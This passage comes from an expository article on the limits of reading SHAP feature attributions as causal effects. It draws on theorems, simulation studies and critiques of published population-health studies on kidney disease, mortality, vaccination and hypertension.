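A model with a single feature shows why, because completeness forces the SHAP value to be $f(x)-E[f(X)]$. Suppose two models predict blood pressure from age, and both predict 130 for a person aged 60 and 120 on average. Age then has a SHAP value of +10 in both, even if the prediction rises with age at 60 in one model and falls in the other. The proof generalises this example. Whatever the model does near the person, its predictions elsewhere can be changed until the average gives any chosen SHAP value. A positive SHAP value therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, and a value of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that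 took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio.

The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, so SHAP values may still be informative about the particular models that people train. It does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour SHAP recovers exactly. The proof covers only marginal SHAP, although the authors expect a similar result for the conditional version. It also assumes that the class includes continuous functions made of straight pieces, so it does not strictly cover tree ensembles, which are step functions. That exemption seems partly technical, because changing the value of a distant leaf shifts the average prediction, and with it the SHAP value, without changing predictions near the person.

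Two further results suggest that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. For simple curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of the SHAP value doesn't match the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether SHAP values could predict how the networks' outputs changed when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. In almost all the tests, the predictions were close to random guessing. None of the models was a tree ensemble, so how often SHAP misleads about the local behaviour of a fitted forest remains an empirical question.

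They propose changing the input and computing the prediction again. This takes little computation for most tree ensembles, and it is probably worth doing for anyone who wants to know how a forest responds to a feature. But the result still describes only the forest. In the half-and-half forest, raising the postcode score by one point raises the predicted blood pressure by 0.5 mm Hg but does not change the person's blood pressure.

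## Simulations in which the true causes are known

The postcode example had two features and models specified by hand. Simulations can show how an ordinary tree ensemble behaves when it is trained on data from thousands of people. Researchers write the causal equations, generate a population from them and fit a model to the data. They can then compare the model's SHAP values with the causal effects they set in the equations.

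### Kidney disease among hospital patients

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated the diagnosis of kidney disease in a hospital. In the simulated population, hypertension, age and diabetes each raise the risk of kidney disease directly. Smoking also raises the risk, but only by causing hypertension. Diabetes leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on kidney disease. Older people and people with kidney disease are more likely to be in hospital.

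Carriero and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 patients and tested it on another 100,000. Its four features were smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. The data did not record diabetes and covered only hospital patients. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.80, so given one random patient with kidney disease and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with the disease 80% of the time. The model was also well calibrated, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% had the disease.

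This is a respectable clinical model by the usual standards. Yet TreeSHAP ranked insulin first, although it has no effect in the simulation, and smoking last, although it is a real cause. Older patients also had lower SHAP values for age than younger patients, even though age raises the risk.

Smoking ranked last because it affects kidney disease only by causing hypertension. Suppose that 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have hypertension, and that kidney disease affects 30% of people with hypertension and 10% of people without it. The risk is then 18% for smokers and 14% for non-smokers, so smoking adds four percentage points. But smokers and non-smokers with the same hypertension status have the same risk, so adding smoking to a model that already includes hypertension does not improve its predictions. Carriero and colleagues point out that it would be wrong to conclude from the ranking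 that smoking does not cause kidney disease.

Age has the wrong sign because hospital admission is a collider of age and kidney disease. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 younger people and 200 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease, and 80% of those with the disease are in hospital. Of those without it, 5% of the younger and 40% of the older people are in hospital for some other reason. The hospital then has 125 younger patients, of whom 80 (64%) have kidney disease, and 480 older patients, of whom 160 (33%) have it. Older people have twice the risk of younger people in the population but about half their risk in the hospital.

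The negative SHAP values for age therefore describe the hospital's patients correctly. Carriero and colleagues conclude that a surprising sign does not mean the model is faulty, and that age may be worth keeping if doctors will use the model in similar hospitals. However, it would be a mistake to tell the public that ageing protects the kidneys.

Insulin ranked first because it is a proxy for the missing diabetes diagnosis. If the data had included diabetes, insulin would probably have lost most of its importance. Someone who acted on the ranking might withhold insulin, which would not prevent kidney disease and would harm patients with diabetes.

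Testing the model on 100,000 more patients could not reveal any of this, because the same equations generated them.

The simulation is a single example, and Carriero and colleagues chose its structure to produce these errors. If the link between diabetes and insulin had been weaker, for example, insulin would have ranked lower. The simulation shows that a well-calibrated tree ensemble can reverse the causal ranking, but not that this is typical. Carriero and colleagues could also explain each error because they had drawn the diagram. They note that explaining errors becomes much harder with hundreds of features and an incomplete understanding of the disease.

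### The warning in SHAP's own documentation

An article in SHAP's own documentation gave an early warning of the same kind. Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product and used XGBoost to predict who would renew. They gave the model eight features but withheld two causes of renewal: how much each subscriber needed the product and how many software bugs they had encountered.

The three features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values were the discount offered, advertising spend and the number of bugs reported. The SHAP values for one of them had the wrong sign, and the other two features had no causal effect.

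| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | Unmeasured need for the product |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Unmeasured need for the product |
| Advertising spend | None | Positive | Overlap with measured causes |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but too small | A mediator in the model |
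| Regional economy | Positive | About right | – |

In the published code, raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% adds 0.175 to a subscriber's log-odds of renewal, while one extra unit of need adds 1.26. The simulated sales staff give larger discounts to people who need the product less, so a large discount is mainly a sign of low need. The much larger effect of need hides the small benefit of the discount. People who need the product also use it more and are more likely to report its bugs, so bug reports predict renewal.

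The error for advertising has a different source, because the data contained everything needed to correct it. The simulated company spends more on advertising to people who use the product often or have recently upgraded, both of which raise renewal. In the deprivation example, boosted trees would mostly split on a well-measured cause rather than its proxy. Here advertising spend carries information about two causes, and XGBoost favours simple models, so it can use fewer splits by splitting on advertising spend instead of on both causes.

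Dillon and colleagues point out that people are more likely to notice errors that look implausible. Nobody would believe that more bugs lead to more renewals, so an analyst would investigate that result. But a finding that advertising increases renewals looks plausible, so the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money. Checking a SHAP ranking for plausibility therefore removes only the absurd errors. In a health study, the remaining errors would tend to involve features that researchers already suspected of being causes.

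Sales calls cause renewals in the simulation, partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. The coefficients in the code imply that one more call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewal, of which only 0.035 is a direct effect. The model also included interactions, so SHAP attributed much of the calls' effect to them. Dillon and colleagues then fitted a model with sales calls as its only feature, and its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This worked because the simulation assigns sales calls at random. Dropping the other features would make the estimates worse for an exposure with confounders.

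The SHAP values for the economy matched its true effect on renewal because the simulation draws the economy independently of every other cause of renewal, measured or unmeasured. A randomised experiment achieves roughly the same independence, which Dillon and colleagues say is uncommon without one.

The part of this condition that concerns measured features is easy to check. The study's bar chart groups features that carry redundant information about renewal, and it showed little redundancy between the economy and the other features. But the discount and bugs-reported features also looked fairly independent of the other measured features, and both were badly confounded. Double machine learning, which estimates one feature's effect at a time, corrected the result for advertising but not for discount, because it too needs data on the confounders.

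### Rules about the timing of childhood adversity

Better data would have prevented several of these errors. A model with a record of diabetes would probably have assigned insulin small SHAP values, and a record of need would have reduced the error about discounts. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* (Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which no relevant data were missing and SHAP values still gave a wrong account of the causes.

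They simulated 100,000 children from birth to their sixteenth birthday, based on a Danish cohort. Each child had three fixed characteristics (mother's age, parental diabetes and parental ethnicity) and a yearly count of three kinds of adverse event, labelled Loss, SES (for socioeconomic status) and Dynamic. Twelve rules then determined twelve disease outcomes. There were three rules for each of four patterns from life-course epidemiology, which studies how the timing of exposures affects later health:

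- Period rules depend on the age at exposure, such as at least one Loss event in the first two years of life.
- Repeats rules require an accumulation, such as four or more consecutive Dynamic events.
- Order rules require one kind of event to come before another.
- Timing rules require different events to occur close together, such as Loss and SES events in the same year.

Coupland and colleagues fitted logistic regression, XGBoost and four neural networks to each outcome. To imitate messy records, they switched 10% of the positive outcomes in the training data to negative and the same number of negative outcomes to positive. The test data had no such errors, so a model that learned the rule perfectly could score 100%.

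Under the third order rule, which was among the harder ones, a child developed the disease if a Dynamic event came before the first Loss event and no SES event occurred. Only 1.8% of the children met this rule. For such rare outcomes, Coupland and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high only if a model finds most of the cases with few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 1.8%. Logistic regression scored 17%, and XGBoost scored 94%.

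XGBoost had clearly learned a lot about the rule. But for a child with the disease, it gave some Dynamic events positive SHAP values and others negative ones, although only the first Dynamic event mattered. InceptionTime, a neural network that scored 99.98%, gave all of this child's Dynamic events negative values, as if they had protected the child, who would not have developed the disease without them. Some models, including XGBoost, correctly gave negative values to an SES event in a child without the disease, but none of the models showed the true role of the Dynamic events.

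The difficulty comes from the rule's interactions and timing, not from confounding, because the rule used only recorded events and nothing else affected the outcome. A Dynamic event matters only if a Loss event follows it, no earlier Dynamic event has already produced the effect, and no SES event cancels the effect. SHAP gives each event a single number, which cannot represent these conditions. Suppose a child has a Dynamic event at age four and a Loss event at nine. Both events would get positive values under the rule "Dynamic before Loss" and also under the rule "both, in any order", so a researcher could not tell from that child's values which rule was true.

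Under the true rule, an additional Dynamic event can never prevent the disease, so marginal SHAP applied to the rule itself would never give such an event a negative value. The negative values must therefore come either from the fitted models, which may behave oddly for unusual histories, or from a SHAP calculation that uses correlations or approximations. For example, if children with Dynamic events also tend to have SES events, conditional SHAP could give a Dynamic event a negative value. The negative values occurred despite a near-perfect score in the test data.

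SHAP did better on simpler rules. The third period rule adds up a child's Loss events and gives earlier ones more weight. The plots correctly showed Loss as the only influential feature and its influence fading with age. For the first order rule, which is the third order rule without the condition about SES events, the SHAP values for two children also matched the causal pattern. The child with the disease had large positive values for the Dynamic and Loss events. The child without it had a positive value for the Loss event, offset by negative values for the absence of any earlier Dynamic event.

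The order of events was impossible to see in the beeswarm plots for the whole population, because each plot combined either all the ages or all the features. Most models' plots did correctly show Dynamic and Loss as the most influential features. (Coupland and colleagues call this the third order rule in their text, but the figure's caption and their description of the rule match the first.) Published studies usually print the population plot, so their readers would learn that both kinds of event matter but not that the order matters too.

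Coupland and colleagues judged by eye how well the SHAP values matched the rules, looking at only a few children per rule, so their study does not give a failure rate. The simulation was also an easier test than real data would be because, as they acknowledge, it left out measurement error, unmeasured confounding and selection bias.

### Varying the causal structure

The simulations so far each use one structure or one set of rules. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) compared two structures, each with 10,000 observations and eight features. In the first, all eight features were independent causes with equal effects, and a random forest's SHAP values were about equal, as they should be.

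In the second structure, the features caused one another. Three of its equations are enough to show what happened, with each $U$ standing for random noise:

$$D=-2X+U_D,\qquad Y=2K-D+U_Y,\qquad H=0.5\,Y+U_H.$$

Raising $X$ by one unit lowers $D$ by two, which raises the outcome $Y$ by two. $X$ has a correlation of 0.92 with $Y$. $H$ is an effect of $Y$, so changing $H$ would not change $Y$. When the forest used all eight features, only $H$ had a notable SHAP value, and the other seven, including $X$, looked unimportant.

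This happened because $H$ is almost an exact copy of the outcome at half the scale. Health surveys that measure everything at the same time can easily contain such features. In a model of depression, for example, poor sleep and missed workdays may partly result from the depression.

Vowels then removed $H$, and most of the credit in the forest went to $C$ and $D$. This seems strange because $C$ affects the outcome only through $X$ and then $D$, and Vowels calls the forest's behaviour completely unpredictable. The equations suggest that $C$ got credit because, although the direct causes of the outcome are $K$ and $D$, $C$ and $D$ together also predict it closely ($Y$ is approximately $C-D/2$). $C$ alone also has a stronger correlation with the outcome than $K$ does (0.76 compared with −0.59), so a tree could easily split on $C$ early. Only someone who already had the causal equations could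 work this out, which supports Vowels's broader point.

Two structures are still a small sample, and their designer picked them. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) instead generated causal models at random, 500 for each of eight settings. They fitted LightGBM to data from each model, computed path-dependent TreeSHAP and compared the results with the true effects. They defined a feature's effect as the change in the average outcome, in standard deviations of the outcome, when the feature moves from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

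The correlation between SHAP values and the true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. In linear models with non-Gaussian noise, it fell from 0.51 with five features to 0.44 with eight and 0.34 with thirteen. Adding hidden confounders lowered the five-feature correlation only slightly, to 0.48. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation was present even when the data included every common cause.

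The plain correlation between each feature and the outcome tracked the true effects at least as well as SHAP in all eight settings, and usually better. With thirteen features, it scored 0.52. One plausible reason is that a feature's correlation with the outcome includes its effects through mediators. On this evidence, fitting a complex model and explaining it with SHAP can be a less accurate guide to causal effects than a list of correlations.

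Flaxman and colleagues also tested small structures one at a time, with 50 random versions of each:

| Role of the feature | True effect | SHAP importance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 1.33 | 0.52 |
| Cause that acts through a measured mediator | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| The mediator | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| No effect, but shares a measured confounder with the outcome | 0 | 0.07 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.52 |
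| Collider: common effect of the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.53 |

The two columns use different scales, so scores are best compared between rows within a column. An effect of the outcome scored exactly as high as a direct cause. A cause that acts through a mediator scored about the same as a feature with no effect. SHAP handled measured confounding fairly well, because the model had the confounder as an input and used it instead.

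The researchers had an interest in the result, since the study introduces a competing method, FADO, that predicts causal effects directly from a table of data. They trained FADO on the same kinds of random causal models they used in the test, which favours it over SHAP. That doesn't change SHAP's own correlations with the true effects, and better-known causal methods also did badly. Causal forests, which adapt random forests to estimate treatment effects, scored between 0.13 and 0.58 when the researchers fitted one for each feature in turn, which is another form of the Table 2 fallacy.

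Correlation among features can distort their ranking even without mediators, hidden confounders or effects of the outcome. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true ranking. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of only about 0.20 but some much stronger pairs. They fitted four kinds of model, including random forests and gradient boosting, and applied SHAP and three other explanation methods. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

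The estimated and true rankings of the top ten features agreed almost perfectly when features were independent. When features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the model and method, and it was negative in some runs. Features among the three strongest causes sometimes dropped out of the estimated top ten. An analyst with a single real dataset has the equivalent of one run and cannot tell whether its ranking is accurate.

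These figures cover four methods, so they don't measure SHAP alone. Matching ranks is also hard when several weights are similar, because a small error can swap two features. Still, the setting was very favourable to a causal reading, because every feature acted directly on the outcome and the data omitted only noise.

### Does better prediction help?

Carriero's kidney model had an AUROC of 0.80. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more accurate model would give a more accurate causal picture, using simulated loan decisions for 5,000 applicants. They trained neural networks to AUROCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99 and compared the SHAP values with the true effects of ten features.

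The first comparison checked whether a feature's SHAP value had the same sign as its effect, and SHAP did no better than random numbers. This test was too harsh. As the formula for linear models implies, a feature with a positive effect has a negative SHAP value for anyone whose value of that feature is below average, so SHAP fails the test even when it works exactly as intended. The test is fair only as a check on researchers who read the sign of a SHAP value as the sign of the effect.

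Dividing each SHAP value by the person's distance from the mean removes the problem. For the network with an AUROC of 0.93, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near zero to about 0.6. With this correction, more accurate networks had SHAP values closer to the truth. But even at an AUROC of 0.99, the SHAP values put some effects in the wrong order and gave some the wrong sign. For example, marriage helped applicants partly by making them more likely to have a cosigner. In data with that link, the SHAP values for marriage almost never had the correct sign.

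The models were neural networks, and tree ensembles might do somewhat better or worse, but the pattern fits the other simulations. Poor accuracy is a good reason to distrust a ranking, since the model has not even captured the associations, but the other reasons for distrust remain when accuracy is high.

In one experiment with three binary features, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) computes SHAP values from the true equation for the outcome instead of a trained model, so better training could not have improved the predictions. Both marginal and conditional SHAP still failed to reflect the causal structure. The equation for the outcome does not contain the features' effects on one another, so predicting the outcome more accurately would not reveal them.

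High accuracy can even be a sign that a model relies on a variable that isn't a cause. Flaxman and colleagues took a real marketing experiment, in which a company randomly chose who received an email, and added a column that copied the outcome with some noise. LightGBM then predicted visits to the company's website with an AUROC of 0.998. The accuracy came entirely from the added column, which SHAP ranked first. FADO, their own method, also gave this column a large effect. In a health study, a test that doctors order only once they suspect the disease could similarly improve the predictions while lowering the SHAP values of the causes.

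None of these numbers should be used as an error rate for published research. Carriero, Dillon and Vowels built structures that they expected to cause problems. Flaxman and colleagues used random causal models, which are less selective, but they did not design them to resemble a health survey, and a correlation of 0.5 in those models is little evidence about a cohort study of heart disease. Some real studies avoid the worst cases. For example, if researchers measure every feature years before the diagnosis, few of the features are likely to be effects of the disease.

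That precaution does not address mediators or missing confounders, which probably affect most health datasets. How much they distort a particular ranking depends on the study's features, population and claims.

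## Published population health studies examined closely

In a real study, unlike a simulation, the true effects are unknown, so readers can't check a SHAP ranking against them. They can still check whether the conclusions follow from the data and the model. Between the results and the policy advice, papers often go from describing the model's predictions to making claims about what affects people's health, and readers can usually find where this happens.

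### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known warning predates SHAP and comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program, which produced readable rules, inferred that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

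The rule was correct as a prediction, as long as doctors kept treating asthma patients the same way. But the project's purpose was to help decide who needed a hospital bed. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. If nearly every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the recorded death rate for asthma patients will be close to 5%. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would raise their risk of death to 20%.

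Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It contained the asthma pattern, but they could see it and change the weight. They assumed the neural networks had also learned the pattern, and they could not tell whether the networks had learned other dangerous ones.

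Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model to data from 14,199 of the patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten pairwise interactions. They centred each curve to average zero across patients. In an additive model, the height of such a curve is exactly the marginal SHAP value, so a SHAP plot would have shown much the same thing.

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the original project had missed both of these patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they say this needs investigation. Patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen test also had a low predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy.

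They propose deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. This removes a dangerous error, but it doesn't estimate how likely an asthma patient is to die at home. It also relies on someone noticing the problem, which is easy with asthma but much harder with a blood test.

Even the accepted explanation is partly a guess. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* contains a first-hand account of the meeting where the researchers asked the doctors about the rule. The doctors said that asthma patients "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care, and probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help faster. Sending these patients home would be dangerous if intensive care saved them, but might be less so if they did well because they arrived early. The model cannot separate the two explanations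 because its 46 features do not include intensive care.

### Twenty years of deaths in an American survey

Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model is a harder case because none of its results look wrong. The survey examined its participants between 1971 and 1974, and 4,785 of the 14,407 people in the model had died by 1992. In the beeswarm plot, the long tails of the medical measurements all pointed towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues write that this implies "many ways to die abnormally early" but few ways to live abnormally long.

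In the plot, unusual measurements sometimes raised the predicted risk a lot and never lowered it by as much. Calling the measurements "ways to die" implies that they cause death, which the plot doesn't show. An abnormal blood test may reflect something that kills people, or it may be a sign of a disease that does, and correcting the test result would help only in the first case. The choice of features could also explain the lack of equally large reductions in predicted risk. Doctors design most tests to detect disease, so a survey built from such tests includes many measurements that can identify a dying person and few that can identify an exceptionally robust one.

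The same model gave a blood pressure reading of 180 more weight at younger ages. Lundberg and colleagues first described this cautiously, writing that early-onset high blood pressure is "more concerning to the model" than late-onset. But the model used a person's reading and age, which don't show when high blood pressure began. A 70-year-old with a reading of 180 may have had high blood pressure since age 40.

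The model predicts the logarithm of the death rate, so its SHAP values measure relative changes. Suppose that high blood pressure doubles a 40-year-old's yearly risk of death from 0.2% to 0.4%, and raises a 70-year-old's from 3% to 4.5%. The increase is larger for the younger person on the log scale (0.69 compared with 0.41), but more than seven times larger for the older person in percentage points. A health department deciding whom to treat first could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the plot, even if every association in it were causal.

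Lundberg and colleagues mainly wanted to demonstrate their method, and they hedge some of their explanations. For example, they call it "plausible" that heart disease explains why the gap in risk between men and women peaks at about 60.

### Comparing countries by their SHAP rankings

*Revisiting the social determinants of health with explainable AI* (Yan, 2025) examined how well social circumstances predict death in later life, and whether the most important factors differ between countries. The data came from surveys of people aged 50 and over in the United States (the Health and Retirement Study), several European countries (SHARE) and England (ELSA). Yan compared a range of algorithms, found that LightGBM predicted best, and ranked the factors by mean absolute SHAP value.

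| | United States | Europe | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13,210 | 17,818 | 8,389 |
| Factors in the model | 61 | 25 | 25 |
| Period for counting deaths | 2008–2019 | 2006–2021 | 2005–2012 |
| AUPRC from random guessing | 0.315 | 0.214 | 0.169 |
| AUPRC from age and gender only | 0.675 | 0.566 | 0.529 |
| AUPRC from all factors | 0.698 | 0.586 | 0.533 |
| Factors with a mean absolute SHAP value above 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

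Age and gender alone achieve 94% of the full model's improvement over guessing in the United States, 95% in Europe and 99% in England. In England, the full model improves on the age-and-gender model's score by 0.004, which is less than the standard error of either score (0.007). The English gain looks larger on the AUROC, which rises from 0.818 to 0.832. Some of these gains may also come from the difference in algorithm, because the age-and-gender model is a logistic regression.

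The small gain does not rule out a substantial effect of social conditions on survival. For instance, an exposure that almost everyone has had could cause many deaths without helping to predict who dies. But the small gain is a reason to be careful with the SHAP chart for England, which has the longest list of important factors even though its model gained the least from them.

A model can use a factor that doesn't improve its predictions. Inactivity becomes more common with age, so a tree can split on inactivity instead of age, which shifts some of the attribution from age to inactivity. Yan suggests that the long English list may be due to the model's weaker performance and incomplete coverage of the factors. Yan also calls the SHAP values of factors above the 0.1 cut-off "stable", but the cut-off is based on size. The values come from one representative model per survey, which cannot show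 how much they would vary.

Current smoking is a good test of what a difference between countries can mean. It passed the cut-off in Europe and England but not in the United States. The mean absolute SHAP value of an exposure, $2p(1-p)\beta$ in a model without interactions, depends on how common the exposure is as well as on its effect. The SHAP values here must be in log-odds, because those for age average more than 1.5 among the oldest people and a probability cannot change by more than 1. Suppose that smoking adds 0.4 to the log-odds of death everywhere:

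| Survey | Current smokers | Mean absolute SHAP value if $\beta=0.4$ | Above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 48% | 0.20 | Yes |
| England | 18% | 0.12 | Yes |
| United States | 12% | 0.08 | No |

An identical effect in all three places would therefore produce the pattern Yan found. Yan also attributes smoking's prominence in Europe to the larger number of smokers. The 48% figure is so far above the other two that it would be worth checking whether the surveys recorded smoking the same way.

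The choice of survey questions can also change the ranks. Income ranked fourth in England and lower in the United States, and Yan suggests that this is because the English model included income but not wealth, while the American model included both. If both variables reflect a person's resources, the model will split the credit between them. The surveys also counted deaths over periods of about 7 to 15 years, and a factor that predicts death within a few years may not be the best predictor over a longer period.

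Low physical activity ranked high in both the United States and England. It may well shorten lives, but people who are already ill also exercise less, and none of the seven groups of factors covers existing illness. The high ranking of inactivity is therefore probably due partly to diseases that the model did not include.

Yan mostly describes the factors as predictors, but the introduction says that revealing "the impact and direction of predictors" can lead to better policy, which suggests that the factors are causes. A health ministry could easily conclude that Americans should exercise more while Europeans should quit smoking. The limitations section says that only 25 of the 61 American factors have European counterparts, that all the countries are rich, and that the data lack biological and genetic variables, but it doesn't mention confounding.

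A fairer comparison would use the same factors and the same length of follow-up in every country. Yan's separate analysis of groups of factors avoids some of the problems, because it measures how much each group improves the predictions without dividing credit between, say, income and wealth. The countries looked more alike in that analysis, with demographic and socioeconomic factors contributing the most in all three surveys.

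### Outcomes built from the features

American health plans report the proportion of children who have received ten recommended vaccines by their second birthday. Ruan (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Health Informatics in HEDIS Childhood Immunization Status*, found that this proportion fell from 53.7% in 2021 to 44.6% in 2023. To find out which vaccines were responsible, Ruan trained a random forest on 16,021 children to predict whether a child had all ten vaccines from ten yes-or-no indicators, one for each vaccine. Influenza and rotavirus had the highest mean absolute SHAP values, and Ruan calls them the "strongest component-level drivers" of completion.

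Ruan acknowledges that the ten features define the outcome, so near-perfect accuracy was to be expected and is not evidence of predictive power. We can then work out what the SHAP ranking must be.

Let $x_j$ be 1 if a child has had vaccine $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_j$ be the proportion of children who have had it. Completion is the product of the ten $x_j$. If the vaccines are independent of one another, the expected completion when only the vaccines in group $S$ are known is

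$$v(S)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i\prod_{i\notin S}p_i .$$

Revealing vaccine $j$ replaces $p_j$ with $x_j$, which changes the expected completion by

$$(x_j-p_j)\prod_{i\in S}x_i\prod_{i\notin S,\,i\ne j}p_i .$$

This change is never negative for a child who has had vaccine $j$, and never positive for a child who has not. Now average it over all the children who have had vaccine $j$. Each remaining $x_i$ averages $p_i$, so the result is $(1-p_j)\prod_{i\neq j}p_i$, whatever the order of revealing. These children are a proportion $p_j$ of the total, so they contribute $(1-p_j)\prod_i p_i$ to the population average. The other children contribute the same amount with a minus sign, because each vaccine's SHAP values average zero. Dropping the minus signs gives

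$$\text{mean}\,|\phi_j|=2(1-p_j)\prod_{i=1}^{10}p_i .$$

The product is the same for every vaccine, so the ranking depends only on $1-p_j$, the proportion of children who have not had the vaccine.

With two vaccines, A at 60% coverage and B at 90%, the average completion is 0.54 and the SHAP values are:

| Vaccines received | Share of children | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
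| Both | 54% | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| A only | 6% | +0.18 | −0.72 |
| B only | 36% | −0.57 | +0.03 |
| Neither | 4% | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| **Mean absolute value** | | **0.432** | **0.108** |

The mean for A is four times the mean for B, matching the ratio of children who lack each (40% for A and 10% for B). A list of coverage rates would give the same ranking without a random forest.

In practice, children who miss one vaccine often miss others, and this can change the ranking. If every child without B also lacked A, completion would depend on A alone, and splitting on B would add no information. The ranking would still only summarise which vaccines children had missed.

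That summary can support some decisions. In the two-vaccine example, 36% of children lack only A, so giving A to all of them would raise completion from 54% to 90%. Giving B to the 6% who lack only B would raise it to 60%. A health plan with money for one campaign should choose A if the two cost about the same per child. This causal conclusion follows from the definition of the outcome, not from SHAP, and a count of children missing just one vaccine would show it more directly. The plan would also need to know when each vaccine is due, because babies must finish the rotavirus series by eight months of age and a later reminder cannot help.

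The ranking cannot show why children are unvaccinated. Ruan recommends contacting families whose children are due for vaccines, prompting staff during visits and training them to discuss immunisation. Each suggestion assumes a cause, such as forgetting, a missed opportunity or doubts about the vaccine, that none of the ten features measures. A reminder may do little for parents who have refused or families who can't get to a clinic. Ruan warns that the SHAP values are not causal effects, but also writes that SHAP identified the vaccines "driving noncompletion".

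The ranking doesn't explain the fall in completion either, because the model pooled all three years. A vaccine with coverage of 60% in every year would rank high without contributing to the decline.

*Coverage of the influenza and pneumococcal vaccinations*, a study of older Canadians, used a random forest to predict who had a flu vaccine from factors such as age, province, language and contact with doctors. Seeing a family doctor in the past year ranked first by how much accuracy fell when each feature was shuffled. By mean absolute SHAP value, it ranked last of the six factors the study highlighted, and age ranked first. Even a high rank would not prove that more appointments lead to more vaccinations, since people who want a flu shot have a reason to see a doctor.

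An outcome can also overlap with the features in a less visible way. Peng (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying determinants of high hypertension burden*, used XGBoost to classify 1,385 Maryland census tracts by whether they had a high rate of hypertension. The share of Black residents ranked first, followed by the share of people over 65 and the share without a high school diploma. Peng treats the race variable as a proxy for segregation and unequal resources and rejects any biological interpretation.

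However, the hypertension rates were model estimates published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to *Population Estimates and Hypertension and Diabetes Prevalence*, the agency combines a health survey with census data through multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates a rate for each type of person, then weights the rates by how many people of each type live in the tract. If the types depend on age, race and education, as they commonly do, the method itself can produce a higher estimate for a tract with more older or Black residents, and XGBoost would then partly be recovering the agency's formula.

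Peng presents the results as evidence for cooling assistance and other measures. Lack of air conditioning ranked sixth, but in the study's table no tract has more than 2.4% of households without it. The same table puts the average share of people without health insurance at 61%, which is far too high for Maryland, so some of the data or labels may be wrong. Even if the data are correct, the ranking does not show that air conditioners would reduce hypertension.

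### From house prices and building sites to policy

Variables in area-level studies are especially likely to be proxies, because a neighbourhood's characteristics tend to be correlated. *Comparative Evaluation of Explainable Machine Learning Versus Linear Regression* (Hashtarkhani, White and colleagues, 2025) predicted lung cancer deaths in US counties. Its random forest explained 42% of the variation, compared with 31% for linear regression. Smoking ranked first, followed by the median home value and the Hispanic share of the population.

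The SHAP plots show that the model predicted fewer deaths where houses cost more. The summary of findings suggests "protective effects" of higher home values, but a rise in house prices is unlikely to prevent lung cancer. Home value probably stands in for other differences between counties, including past smoking. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, but the smoking rates are from 2019 and the deaths are from 2015 to 2019. If house prices are correlated with past smoking, the forest will use them to predict deaths.

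Hashtarkhani and colleagues acknowledge that county data limit causal inference and that the dates of the data may not allow for the delay between exposure and cancer. Their main recommendation, to help people in high-risk regions stop smoking, is sound because decades of other research support it, and the SHAP ranking adds little to that evidence.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive association between control measures and chikungunya fever incidence*, derive a numerical threshold for action. Chikungunya is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. Chancheng, a district of the Chinese city of Foshan, had 1,404 cases in 2025. The researchers trained a random forest to predict cases per 1,000 residents in 143 villages and urban communities. The model explained about 21% of the variation on a log scale.

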